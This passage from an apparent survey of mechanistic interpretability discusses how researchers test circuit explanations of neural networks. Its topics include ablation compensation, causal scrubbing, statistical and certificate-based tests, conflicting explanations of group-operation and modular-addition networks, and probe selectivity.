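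Averages can hide the problem. If a circuit scores 150% on half the prompts and 50% on the rest, its average is 100%. Miller and colleagues found a wide spread of this kind for the name circuit, which matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts. They recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

### Compensation after ablation

Ablating a component can also fail to reveal what it normally does. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers, they expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which do not normally move the name to the output, began doing so. The researchers called them backup name movers and added eight of them to the circuit. They guessed that these backups arose from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network.

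*The Hydra Effect* (2023) found similar compensation between whole layers of attention heads in large language models. As a result, a component's direct contribution to the output and the damage from ablating it were much less closely related than one would expect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured individual heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text. For many heads, later components compensated for only part of the loss when the head was ablated.

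If ablating a component has little effect, it may be unimportant, or another component may have replaced it. The same problem affects whole circuits. *Slaying the Hydra* points out that faithfulness measures how much performance a circuit can support, not how much the intact model depends on it. It adds a "kill" score, the damage from ablating the circuit divided by the damage from ablating all candidate components. In *Sparse Transformer*, some small circuits reproduced a prediction well, but without them the model kept much of its confidence in that prediction.

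Compensation also makes it harder to decide what belongs in the explanation. An account of what GPT-2 does on an ordinary sentence could leave out the backup heads, since they do little there. Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion requires including them, because it covers what the model would do if other heads were missing. Chalmers requires an implementation to behave correctly under other conditions too, but it is debatable whether those conditions include damage to the network.

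### Causal scrubbing

None of these scores tests whether a component does the job the explanation assigns to it. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues published in 2022, describes a method that does. The researcher writes down an algorithm and matches its steps to parts of the network. If this hypothesis is right, replacing a part's activation with one from another input should make no difference as long as the corresponding step has the same value on both inputs. Causal scrubbing simultaneously makes as many of these replacements as the hypothesis allows.

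Suppose that a network receives three numbers and answers True or False. According to the hypothesis, part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B checks the second, and part D returns True if either check succeeds. Part C and the third number do not matter. The test then goes as follows:

1. Draw a reference input, such as (5, 6, 7). According to the hypothesis, D is True.
2. Draw another input on which D is True, such as (2, 9, 1). Here A is False and B is True.
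3. For A, draw an input on which A is also False, such as (1, 8, 5). For B, draw one on which B is True, such as (7, 4, 2). For C, draw any input.
4. Run each part on its own input. Anything that the hypothesis calls irrelevant to a part comes from yet another random input, so A receives 1 as its first number and random second and third numbers.
5. Pass the results to D and compare the network's answer with the correct answer for the reference input.
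6. Repeat this many times and compare the average score with that of the intact network.

A was True on the reference input and is False in the scrubbed run, but the answer should still be True.

Redwood Research first tried the method on a small transformer that judges whether brackets are balanced. They used a scale on which 100% is the performance of the intact network and 0% is its performance when the correct answers are shuffled. Two versions of their explanation recovered 88% and 84%, and the most detailed version recovered 72%. They also tested the usual account of induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence. That account recovered only 35%. After they revised it, mostly by allowing information to flow through more routes, it recovered 86%.

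Like interchange interventions, causal scrubbing replaces activations with ones from real inputs. But it tests only changes that should *not* affect the answer, whereas interchange interventions also test changes that should affect it. This gives vague hypotheses an advantage. For example, a hypothesis that every detail of the input matters allows no real replacements, so it recovers 100%.

Some false hypotheses can also pass:

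- **Features that always occur together.** If two features coincide on every input in the data, the test cannot tell which of them a part detects.
- **Missing opposition.** A hypothesis that ignores components like the negative heads can overestimate the rest and seem to explain all of the performance.
- **Cancellation.** Suppose that a network copies its input, 0 or 1, but the correct answer matches the input only half the time. According to a false hypothesis, the input is irrelevant. Scrubbing replaces it with a random one, and the network is still right half the time.
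- **Steps that are too large.** A network that checks whether 1/x is less than 1/y passes as one that checks whether x is greater than y, because the two checks agree for all positive numbers.

The last two come from *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, an Alignment Forum study that ran the method on small computations whose true structure was known. Cancellation arose mainly where the original computation made many errors. The study also found that causal scrubbing can distinguish between algorithms if the hypothesis names their intermediate steps. For a computation that added four digits in a fixed order, the researchers tested all 24 possible orders. The correct order had an error of zero, swapping the first two digits made no difference, and orders that got more of the partial sums wrong generally had larger errors.

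Comparing the outputs on each input separately would expose the network that copies its input. Another suggestion is to look for the worst replacement the hypothesis allows instead of averaging over all of them. Neither remedy would help with steps that are too large, because the hypothesis doesn't specify what happens inside them.

It is also unclear how to interpret a partial score. A few months after publication, one of the developers admitted to being confused about what such percentages mean, particularly whether a low score means the explanation is mostly right or basically wrong.

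### Comparisons with random circuits

Statistical tests replace the question of whether a score is high enough with a stated null hypothesis. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, derive three strict tests from what an ideal circuit would do:

- **Equivalence.** The null hypothesis is that the circuit outperforms the model on about half of the examples, within a tolerance of ten percentage points. The circuit passes if the data do not reject this.
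- **Independence.** The null hypothesis is that, once the circuit has been removed, the remaining network's score on an example is unrelated to the intact model's. Again, the circuit passes if the data do not reject this.
- **Minimality.** The researchers add a random path to the circuit and measure the effect of removing one of its connections. The null hypothesis for each original connection is that removing it matters more than 90% of such removals. The circuit fails if the data reject this for any connection.

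They applied the tests to six published circuits, including the name circuit, one for induction, one that predicts the next variable name in Python documentation, and one that completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled from known programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
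| Documentation, small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Names, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The first two tests are less strict when there is little data, because a circuit passes if the researchers find no difference. Shi and colleagues did not study how often the tests miss a real difference. The equivalence test also does not account for the size of errors. A circuit that always scored very slightly better than the model would fail, while one that often scored far above the model and equally often far below it could pass.

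In practice, the minimality result means that Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the name circuit, and about half of those in the later-year circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

In a more lenient test, they compared each circuit with 100 random ones. Both GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with up to 90% of the model's connections, so their scores are not due to chance. It is much easier for a circuit to outscore random circuits of the same size. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), each of the 75 circuits ranked above all 100 random circuits it was compared with. This shows that a search found something relevant to the task, but it is only weak evidence that the circuit is complete or that its proposed steps are right.

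### Different data, different circuits

Researchers now usually find circuits with automatic searches, which use a sample of prompts to score each connection's effect and keep the most important connections. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied how much the result depends on the sample. Even when they calculated the effects exactly, the effect of a typical connection in GPT-2 small varied across inputs with a standard deviation of about half its average. With a fast approximation that many searches use, the standard deviation was often larger than the average.

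They then drew 100 new samples from the same data, with replacement, and repeated the whole search on each. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of connections the circuits shared by the number that appeared in at least one of them. Across three models and three tasks, the average overlap was 0.56. Two circuits of 20 connections each with that overlap would share about 14. Rewording the prompts changed the circuits less, with an average overlap of 0.80.

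Changing the search settings had the largest effects. For the later-year task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two versions of the same method found circuits with an overlap of only 0.086. Yet the two circuits disagreed with the full model on 19% and 20% of prompts, so there was almost no reason to prefer either for its accuracy.

On the name task, overlap was as low as 0.071, but this result is less informative because the circuits were poor explanations of the model, and poor explanations can be expected to differ from one another. These circuits had between 3 and 12 connections and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts.

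Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap across at least 100 such samples is above 0.8. They count all connections equally, so an unstable circuit might still have a stable core. They also stress that instability does not prove one network has several equally valid circuits, because some of the instability comes from small samples and approximations.

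### Certificates for claims about circuits

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu et al., 2026) works out how many interventions it takes to establish a claim about a network's internals. It defines a certificate as a rule for when to stop an experiment and declare the claim true. If the claim is false, the chance of ever declaring it true must be at most α (for example, 5%).

The number of interventions depends on the *information distance* D* between the network and the nearest possible network for which the claim is false:

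D* = max over w of min over θ′ of Σₐ wₐ KL(Pₐ ‖ Pₐ′)

Here Pₐ is the probability distribution over results of intervention a on the actual network, and Pₐ′ is the same for a rival network θ′ for which the claim is false. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much evidence one result provides on average for Pₐ against Pₐ′. The weights w describe how often the researcher uses each intervention. D* is the evidence per intervention against the most similar rival, under the best choice of weights. A certificate that is sure to succeed eventually needs at least ln(1/α) ÷ D* interventions on average.

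Take the claim that swapping a certain set of attention heads succeeds more than 90% of the time. If the true rate is 95%, the nearest rival has a rate of 90%, and

D* = 0.95 ln(0.95/0.90) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.10) ≈ 0.0167

With α = 5%, the minimum is about 3.0 ÷ 0.0167, or 180 interventions. If the true rate is 91%, the minimum is about 5,200. Certifying circuits in He and colleagues' experiments took roughly 3.5 to 19 times the minimum.

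If D* is zero, no amount of data is enough. D* is zero when a researcher looks only at inputs and outputs and some rival network gives the same output for every input. For the same reason, more test questions could not identify the algorithm for hierarchical equality.

He and colleagues trained 30 small recurrent networks to report whether the number of 1s so far in a sequence was odd or even, to see how much networks with the same behaviour can differ. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then looked for the smallest set of each network's six hidden units that carried the odd-or-even value. They tested each set with interchange interventions, copying its values from a run on one sequence into a run on another and checking whether the network continued as if it had read the first sequence. The smallest set that passed this test more than 90% of the time had two units in ten networks,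 three in nineteen and four in one.

These sizes depend partly on the threshold. During training, one network's circuit shrank from four units to three when a small change in the network raised the score of its best three-unit set above the 90% threshold. The network's accuracy stayed at 100%.

In seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, He and colleagues tested claims of the form "at most k attention heads are enough". The tasks were indirect object identification, recalling capital cities and answering multiple-choice questions. Before each test, they recorded the claim, the candidate sets of heads and the expected number of interventions. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. In 89% of cases, the number fell within the predicted range.

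Showing that no smaller set of heads is enough takes more interventions, because it requires evidence against every smaller set. Ruling out all single heads in a model took about 1,000 interventions, and ruling out all pairs took 100,000 to 300,000. Using both kinds of certificate, the researchers showed that the number of heads needed varied among three models from one family that were all nearly perfect at recalling capitals. The model with 1.5 billion parameters needed two heads, while a smaller and a larger one each needed three.

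Certificates are clearly better than reading a success rate off a batch of prompts. Claims based on 100 prompts were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time, and claims based on 2,000 prompts were false by that much 16% of the time. No certificate for a language model was false by that much in 3,600 trials.

But a certificate covers only the stated claim about interventions, for prompts drawn in the same way. For the name task, the claim is that copying the outputs of certain heads at the last word from another prompt usually makes the model give that prompt's answer a higher probability than the original answer. In GPT-2 small, copying the outputs of three heads is enough, whereas Wang and colleagues used 26 heads to explain how the model arrives at the answer. Any algorithm whose last step passes the answer through those three heads would satisfy the claim, whether or not it discards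 repeated names.

He and colleagues note that the same certificates apply to learned subspaces. One could therefore certify a parasite feature, such as the one Sutter and colleagues used to change sums by seven with at least 96.6% accuracy. By the formula above, certifying a success rate above 90% would take at least about 95 interventions. The certificate would be correct even though the model has no carry worth seven.

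## Uniqueness: several explanations that pass the same tests

Statisticians call a model identifiable if enough data would settle the values of its parameters. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to interpretability, calling an explanation of a network's behaviour identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of criteria. Researchers seldom claim outright that an explanation is unique, but they often write about "the circuit" for a task, as if there could be only one.

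Having several explanations is a problem only if they conflict. Descriptions at different levels, like Marr's of the cash register, don't conflict, and neither do the AND and OR labellings of a single circuit. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as conflicting if they explain the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but either name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. A difference in location seems less serious, because a network may hold the same value in two layers. Both claims about where the value is are then true, unless one of them rules out other locations.

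### Every circuit in a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to check explanations exhaustively. Their main example computes XOR and has two hidden layers of three neurons each. They searched it with the two strategies that researchers use on larger networks.

One strategy finds a circuit first and then interprets it. The researchers ran every sub-network with the rest of the network removed and kept those that computed XOR perfectly. For each neuron in these circuits, they then looked for a threshold and a logic gate, such as AND, that matched the neuron's activations.

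The other strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. The researchers searched groups of neurons for places with an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%. They did this for two XOR networks of the same size:

| | Circuit first | Algorithm first |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each | Both of the two algorithms tested fit, in 159 places altogether |
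| Another network | 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 interpretations in total | 4 of the 56 algorithms tested fit |

Neither strategy found a unique explanation, but they were not equally permissive. In the second network, interchange interventions rejected 52 of the 56 algorithms.

### How much the interpretations differ

The numbers in the circuit-first column are huge partly because the test is weak. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit in the second network. In the first, the neurons of the first hidden layer compute p ("not both inputs are 1") and q ("neither input is 1"). The next layer computes r ("if p then q") and s ("p or q"), and the output is "not r". The second is identical except that the output is "s and not r".

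| Input | p | q | r | s | "Not r" | "s and not r" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 or 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two interpretations disagree only when r and s are both 0, which never happens on an ordinary run but can happen under an interchange intervention. If we run the network on 01 and copy s from a run on 11, the first interpretation predicts an output of 1 and the second predicts 0, so at least one of them must fail this test.

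Many of the other differences are of the same kind. On the four possible inputs, the 24 interpretations assign only six different patterns of 0s and 1s to the neurons, and even these six seem to have a common source. The thresholds in the list imply that each hidden neuron has three levels of activation, for inputs with no 1s, one or two. A logic gate has only two values, so each interpretation has to group the middle level with one of the others, as the AND and OR labellings of Shagrir's device do. A description in which the neurons track the number of 1s would cover all six patterns.

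The number of interpretations is therefore a poor measure of how many different algorithms remain possible. But the criterion that Méloux and colleagues tested still does not single out one interpretation, since it accepted all 24.

### Larger networks and more tasks

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first strategy. These medians exclude networks for which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid location for an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. The circuit counts are too low because the researchers skipped the larger circuits to keep the search manageable.

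Training a network on several logic gates at once had the opposite effect. The number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose to four, then did not change significantly. Méloux and colleagues had expected the fall, because a network trained on more tasks has fewer neurons available for each. Language models are far larger than these networks but also perform far more tasks, so the two trends don't clearly predict how many explanations a language model would have.

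The researchers also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. They could search only its last few layers, which had three neurons each, and found 3,209 valid circuits. Each of these forms a valid circuit for the full network when combined with all of the earlier layers, so the full network has at least 3,209. This shows that realistic data do not make circuits unique. However, the researchers had designed the last layers to be about as small as the XOR networks, and many of the circuits may differ by only a connection or two, so the experiment does not show that large models have many *algorithms* that fit equally well.

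### Two accounts of multiplying permutations

In one dispute, two groups of researchers trained the same kind of network on the same task and described different algorithms. A permutation of five cards is a way of rearranging them, and there are 120. The network receives two permutations, a and b, and must output the permutation, ab, that has the same effect as performing both. These permutations form what mathematicians call a group, a set whose elements can be combined and undone according to certain rules. The network has one hidden layer, usually with 128 neurons.

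Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained it using representation theory, which studies groups by means of matrices. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. Their proposed algorithm has three steps:

1. Convert the inputs into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
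3. For every possible answer c, compute the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c.

If c is the right answer, the last product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace.

They had four kinds of evidence. The traces for just two representations, one with 4 × 4 matrices and one that only records whether a permutation is even or odd, explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's output scores. The same two representations accounted for almost all of the input weights. They could read the matrices ρ(ab) off the hidden layer almost exactly. Removing the hidden layer's 4 × 4 version of ρ(ab) raised the loss, a measure of error, from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Removing ρ(a) and ρ(b) made no difference.

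In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) found a simpler pattern in individual neurons. Each neuron took only a few values, one for each coset of some subgroup. A subgroup is a smaller group within the full group, such as all permutations that leave card 1 where it is. The cosets of that subgroup sort the permutations by where they send card 1.

In one of their examples, a neuron helps check whether card 1 ends up in position 5. It assigns the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five positions, in order. Suppose the permutation performed first sends card 1 to position 2, which contributes 2. If the other permutation moves the card in position 2 to position 5, it contributes −2, and the sum is zero. If it fills position 5 from position 4 instead, it contributes 2, and the neuron fires with a value of 4. So the neuron fires only if card 1 does not end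 up in position 5. It misses some of these cases because ReLU also turns negative sums into zero, but a neuron with the signs reversed can detect them. With enough such neurons, the network can identify the answer by elimination.

When Stander and colleagues removed the neurons that did not fit this description, accuracy did not change in 126 of 128 networks. In one of several interventions, they tested the coset account's prediction that reversing the sign of one permutation's contribution would ruin the result, because the sums would no longer cancel, while reversing both would do no harm. Accuracy was 0% with one sign reversed and 100% with both reversed.

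### Why the same evidence fitted both

Stander and colleagues argued that their account also explained most of the earlier evidence. For the 4 × 4 representation, the reason is that the trace in step 3 is always one less than the number of cards that ab and c put in the same position. The right answer matches ab on all five cards, so its trace is 4. An answer that is wrong by one swap matches on three, so its trace is 2. A network that counts matching positions therefore produces the same pattern of scores as one that multiplies matrices.

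They found no sign that the network multiplied matrices, except in the trivial case of even and odd, where the matrices are the numbers 1 and −1. They also pointed out that matrix multiplication does not predict that neurons take only a few values.

However, their interventions were weaker evidence than they seemed. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated them on networks that add numbers modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, the group's only subgroups are itself and the one containing only zero, so the coset account cannot apply.

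| Intervention | Permutations | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the two inputs' weights | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one contribution | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Add noise with an average of 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

(The figures are average accuracies over 128 networks.) Every intervention had an effect in the same direction. Stander and colleagues had also replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which unexpectedly reduced the loss, and had cited this as something only cosets could explain. The same replacement reduced the loss for addition too. The opposite results would have been strong evidence against cosets, but the actual results also fit other algorithms.

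### What settled the dispute

Wu and colleagues found structure that both groups had missed. Each card corresponds to one of five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space, and a permutation's 4 × 4 matrix rearranges the vectors as the permutation rearranges the cards. A neuron depends only on where these vectors fall along a certain line. The numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 in the example can be read as five such positions.

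Wu and colleagues explain both sets of observations by proving that a neuron's response to one input has this form exactly when it is built from a single irreducible representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had found, and is constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had found. This form also explains why networks learn one of the group's two irreducible representations with 4 × 4 matrices much more often than the other, which Chughtai and colleagues had left open. The common one needs a set of 5 vectors and at least 25 neurons, while the rare one needs 10 vectors and at least 100 neurons.

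Wu and colleagues compared the accounts by turning them into programs that prove a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. Across 100 networks, the coset account never guaranteed an accuracy above 0%. The new account guaranteed 50.4% on average, and 91.7% for the 55 networks in which they found no departure from it. They could not get a useful guarantee from the representation account either, because it leaves out how the ReLU neurons multiply matrices.

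Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee of 0% does not refute an explanation. They may have made unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions when they turned the coset account into a program. Their own account also leaves nearly half of the networks unexplained, although all of those networks show both patterns that the earlier researchers described.

The two groups disagreed less than it first seemed. Both were right about single neurons, and neither had fully explained how the neurons work together. They did disagree about whether the hidden layer multiplies matrices. On that question the new account is closer to Stander and colleagues, since its neurons compare positions along a line. Being able to read ρ(ab) off the hidden layer does not show that the network arrived at it by matrix multiplication. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026)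 has since studied mathematically how training leads networks to irreducible representations. That would not reopen the dispute, because the unified account also includes irreducible representations.

### The clock and the pizza

A similar disagreement arose over modular addition. Networks trained on this task place the numbers around a circle, as on a clock face. In the "clock" algorithm, the network adds the angles of the two inputs, which requires multiplying their coordinates. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found networks that seemed to take the midpoint of the two inputs' points on the circle instead.

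On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards 2, and the midpoint of 6 and 10 lies towards 8. These are opposite directions on one line through the centre, and both pairs add up to 4. Each possible sum has its own line, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is nearest to, like finding a slice of pizza. The method fails for opposite numbers, such as 4 and 10, because their midpoint is the centre. The two algorithms therefore predict different scores for an answer c:

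clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w is the angle between consecutive numbers on the circle. The extra factor in the pizza formula is zero for numbers directly opposite each other on the circle. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in a network without ordinary attention, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. A network with ordinary attention did not show the pizza pattern, and they classified it as a clock.

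There have been two different attempts to reconcile these accounts. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* describes the two circuits as versions of one abstract algorithm based on the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, the remainders after division by 7 and by 13 determine any whole number from 0 to 90. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. Networks seem to do something similar but less exact. Each circle narrows the answer to a set of likely values, and several circles together single out one.

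Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, deny that the circuits differ. They downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained, and grouped the neurons by circle. In both networks, the inputs to these neurons formed a filled disc, as the pizza algorithm predicts, rather than lying around its rim. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. If so, the original explanation of the clock network was wrong. But the scores that Zhong and colleagues used to distinguish the networks did differ, and a shared shape in one layer does not by itself explain why.

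### Comparing algorithms without naming them

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to determine whether two networks run the same algorithm without identifying the algorithm. They treat two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. In practice, they make variants of each network by changing parts that do not matter for the task, then check whether a network's hidden states are more similar to those of its own variants or to those of the other network. Two sets of hidden states count as similar if a linear map can turn each into the other. The score is near 1 if the variants and the other network are the closer match equally often, and 0 if the variants are always closer.

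They tested this method on networks with known algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting, and hard-coded each as a transformer. From each transformer they made 100 variants with different weights and architectures, all at least 96% accurate. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. Scores averaged 0.43 within the sorting group but only 0.01 between sorting and counting networks, so the method also detected that some algorithms were related.

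On indirect object identification, the average score was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier research that found different circuits in the two families. But models in the same family also share training data and much of their design, which could make their hidden states similar even if their algorithms differed.

The method removes the need to choose among thousands of descriptions of one network, but researchers must still decide which maps to allow. Sun and Toneva note that Sutter and colleagues' theorem still applies if any alignment map is allowed. Sun and Toneva's results depend on comparing hidden states linearly, so two networks that ran the same algorithm but encoded its variables very differently might appear different.

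### Whether uniqueness matters

One could argue that only one of several conflicting explanations can be true. On this view, if "this network compares two judgements of sameness" describes how the network works, and a conflicting description passes all the same tests, then the tests are not good enough. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria for people who hold this view, such as requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network or justify leaving it out. Preferring the simplest explanation did not single one out in their experiments, and they doubt that it is reasonable to reject a completely different explanation only because it uses one more neuron.

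They also describe a pragmatic alternative, in which an explanation only has to be useful for some stated purpose, such as predicting or controlling the network. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics without having to choose between them, because the two describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results. Méloux and colleagues see the same attitude in the developers of distributed alignment search, who replied to the "interpretability illusion" argument by stressing that their method still allows prediction and control.

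This position is reasonable if the rival explanations match on everything one wants to predict. The two interpretations of the XOR circuit predict the same output for every input, so someone who only cares about its normal outputs can use either. But they predict different results when s comes from another run, and someone who wanted to modify the network would need to know which is right. A pragmatist therefore has as much reason as anyone to look for cases where the explanations make different predictions.

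A third proposal, which Méloux and colleagues take from a framework inspired by cognitive neuroscience, is to trust an explanation only when several different criteria support it. The dispute over permutations shows why meeting several criteria is not enough. Chughtai and colleagues had four lines of evidence, and Stander and colleagues had a series of interventions, but most of these results would have been the same if the other group had been right. It would have been more useful to work out in advance where the two accounts' predictions differed and test those predictions.

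## Generalisation, simplicity and control tests as limits on the map

A flexible enough alignment map can match a network to almost any algorithm for its task, and even a rotation can make a network appear to use a variable it ignores. Researchers have therefore proposed further conditions a map should meet before anyone treats it as a discovery about the network.

### Unfamiliar inputs

One proposed rule requires swaps made with the map to have the predicted effects on inputs unlike those used to find the map, as well. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that most of an algorithm's explanatory value comes from this kind of generalisation. Researchers see only a small sample of what a network does, and a task such as summarising text has no complete list of instances, so an explanation helps if it predicts what the network will do in cases nobody has tested.

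For an algorithm to account for generalisation, the network must apply the same procedure to new inputs. Suppose that a network solves hierarchical equality by judging whether the symbols in each of two pairs are the same, then comparing the two judgements. If one pair contains two different, unfamiliar symbols, the early layers have to turn it into the state that stands for "different" before the later layers can use it. This will probably happen if the network itself produces that state for unequal pairs, but there is no reason to expect it if only a contrived map picks the state out. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore look for encodings "native to how the system works".

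The argument is plausible, but they do not define "native" separately from success on new inputs, so the rule depends on the tests themselves. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried using known variables to predict when Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer unfamiliar prompts correctly. Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, works like this:

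1. Take an algorithm from earlier research and use distributed alignment search (DAS) on familiar prompts to find the coordinates of one of its variables.
2. Run the model on a new prompt and record those coordinates.
3. Copy them into runs on several familiar prompts that the model answers correctly.
4. Count how often the model then gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

A high count suggests that the model's answer to the new prompt is right. In indirect object identification, for example, the variable records whether the answer is the first or second name in the prompt. If its value is "first" for the new prompt, the model should now complete each familiar prompt with the name that appears first in that prompt.

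Huang and colleagues used five tasks and changed the prompts for each in two ways that should not matter. They compared the method with the model's confidence in its answer and with a probe, a classifier trained to predict correctness from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. The scores below are the probability that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows one change for each task and, for confidence, the best of four versions.

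| Task | Change to the prompts | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price between two amounts? | New currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Indirect object identification | Names in another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts | Different worked examples | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple-choice exams | Distracting text | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
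| Following an instruction | Reworded template | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten settings. The probe had scored higher on the price task with familiar prompts (0.955 against 0.907), so a high score on those prompts did not reliably predict which method would still work when the currency changed.

The size of the advantage depends on how one extracts the answer from the model's output. A version of counterfactual simulation that scored only the first few words of output, without extracting the answer, got 0.624 on the new currency, no better than confidence. Huang and colleagues did not test rival algorithms. They showed that the variables they located help predict success, which is good evidence that the model uses them, but an algorithm that shares those variables and differs elsewhere might predict success just as well. For the exam questions,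 the "algorithm" describes little more than the multiple-choice format.

### Spurious maps that generalise and true ones that fail

A spurious map can pass this test. The map that controlled Llama's sentiment judgements through the topic of a sentence also worked on new nouns and adjectives. The map in the gender example generalises because it is built from two real features that generalise. The diagonal turns a difference in gender into a change of verb for "the uncle" and "the actress" as well as for "the man" and "the woman", because the network encodes the gender of all these words the same way.

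A true claim about a network's algorithm can also fail a generalisation test if the map picks out the wrong direction. Suppose a network stores whether a subject is plural as b and writes "are" if b is above ½. Another coordinate, c, is 1 for nouns that end in "s" and 0 for other nouns, and no later layer uses it. If the training sentences contain only regular nouns, b and c always agree, and DAS may pick the diagonal between them as the direction that encodes number. Swapping the component along this diagonal from "the dogs", at (1, 1), into "the dog", at (0, 0), gives (1, 1), and the network writes "are". Swapping in the component from "the children", at (1, 0), gives (½, ½), and the network still writes "is" because b is not above ½. This failure is evidence against the map, even though the network does choose its verbs by number.

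Huang and colleagues found something similar in real data. Locations with higher interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) generally predicted correctness better, but some early-layer locations with high IIA predicted it poorly on unfamiliar prompts. The researchers suggest that the model computes these values easily whether or not it answers correctly. Such a value could still be a real step in the algorithm. The researchers propose using prediction to choose between locations with similar IIA, which seems better than rejecting every location that predicts poorly.

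The rule is most useful for rejecting maps that have memorised their training data. One such map matched an untrained language model to the name-order algorithm, but the match failed when the names changed. If two algorithms both still match the network after the inputs change, the rule gives no basis for choosing between them.

### The debate about probes

A second rule is to prefer simple maps, because a complicated map may itself perform the computation attributed to the network. Researchers argued about a version of this rule before they had alignment maps. Around 2019, they often trained probes to predict grammatical properties from a network's hidden states and took high accuracy as a sign that the network had learned grammar.

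In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) pointed out that a powerful enough probe can learn any task from a hidden state that loses no information about the input. To measure how much a probe was learning by itself, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so "cat" might always count as a verb. The network cannot have learned these labels, so a probe has to memorise them. They defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

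"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe predicted 97.2% of real part-of-speech labels and 71.2% of random labels correctly. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% on the real labels and 92.8% on the random ones, a selectivity of only 4.5. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real labels by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the usual way to restrain such probes, did not reliably raise selectivity.

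Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy may be higher on the first layer simply because word identity is easier to decode from it.

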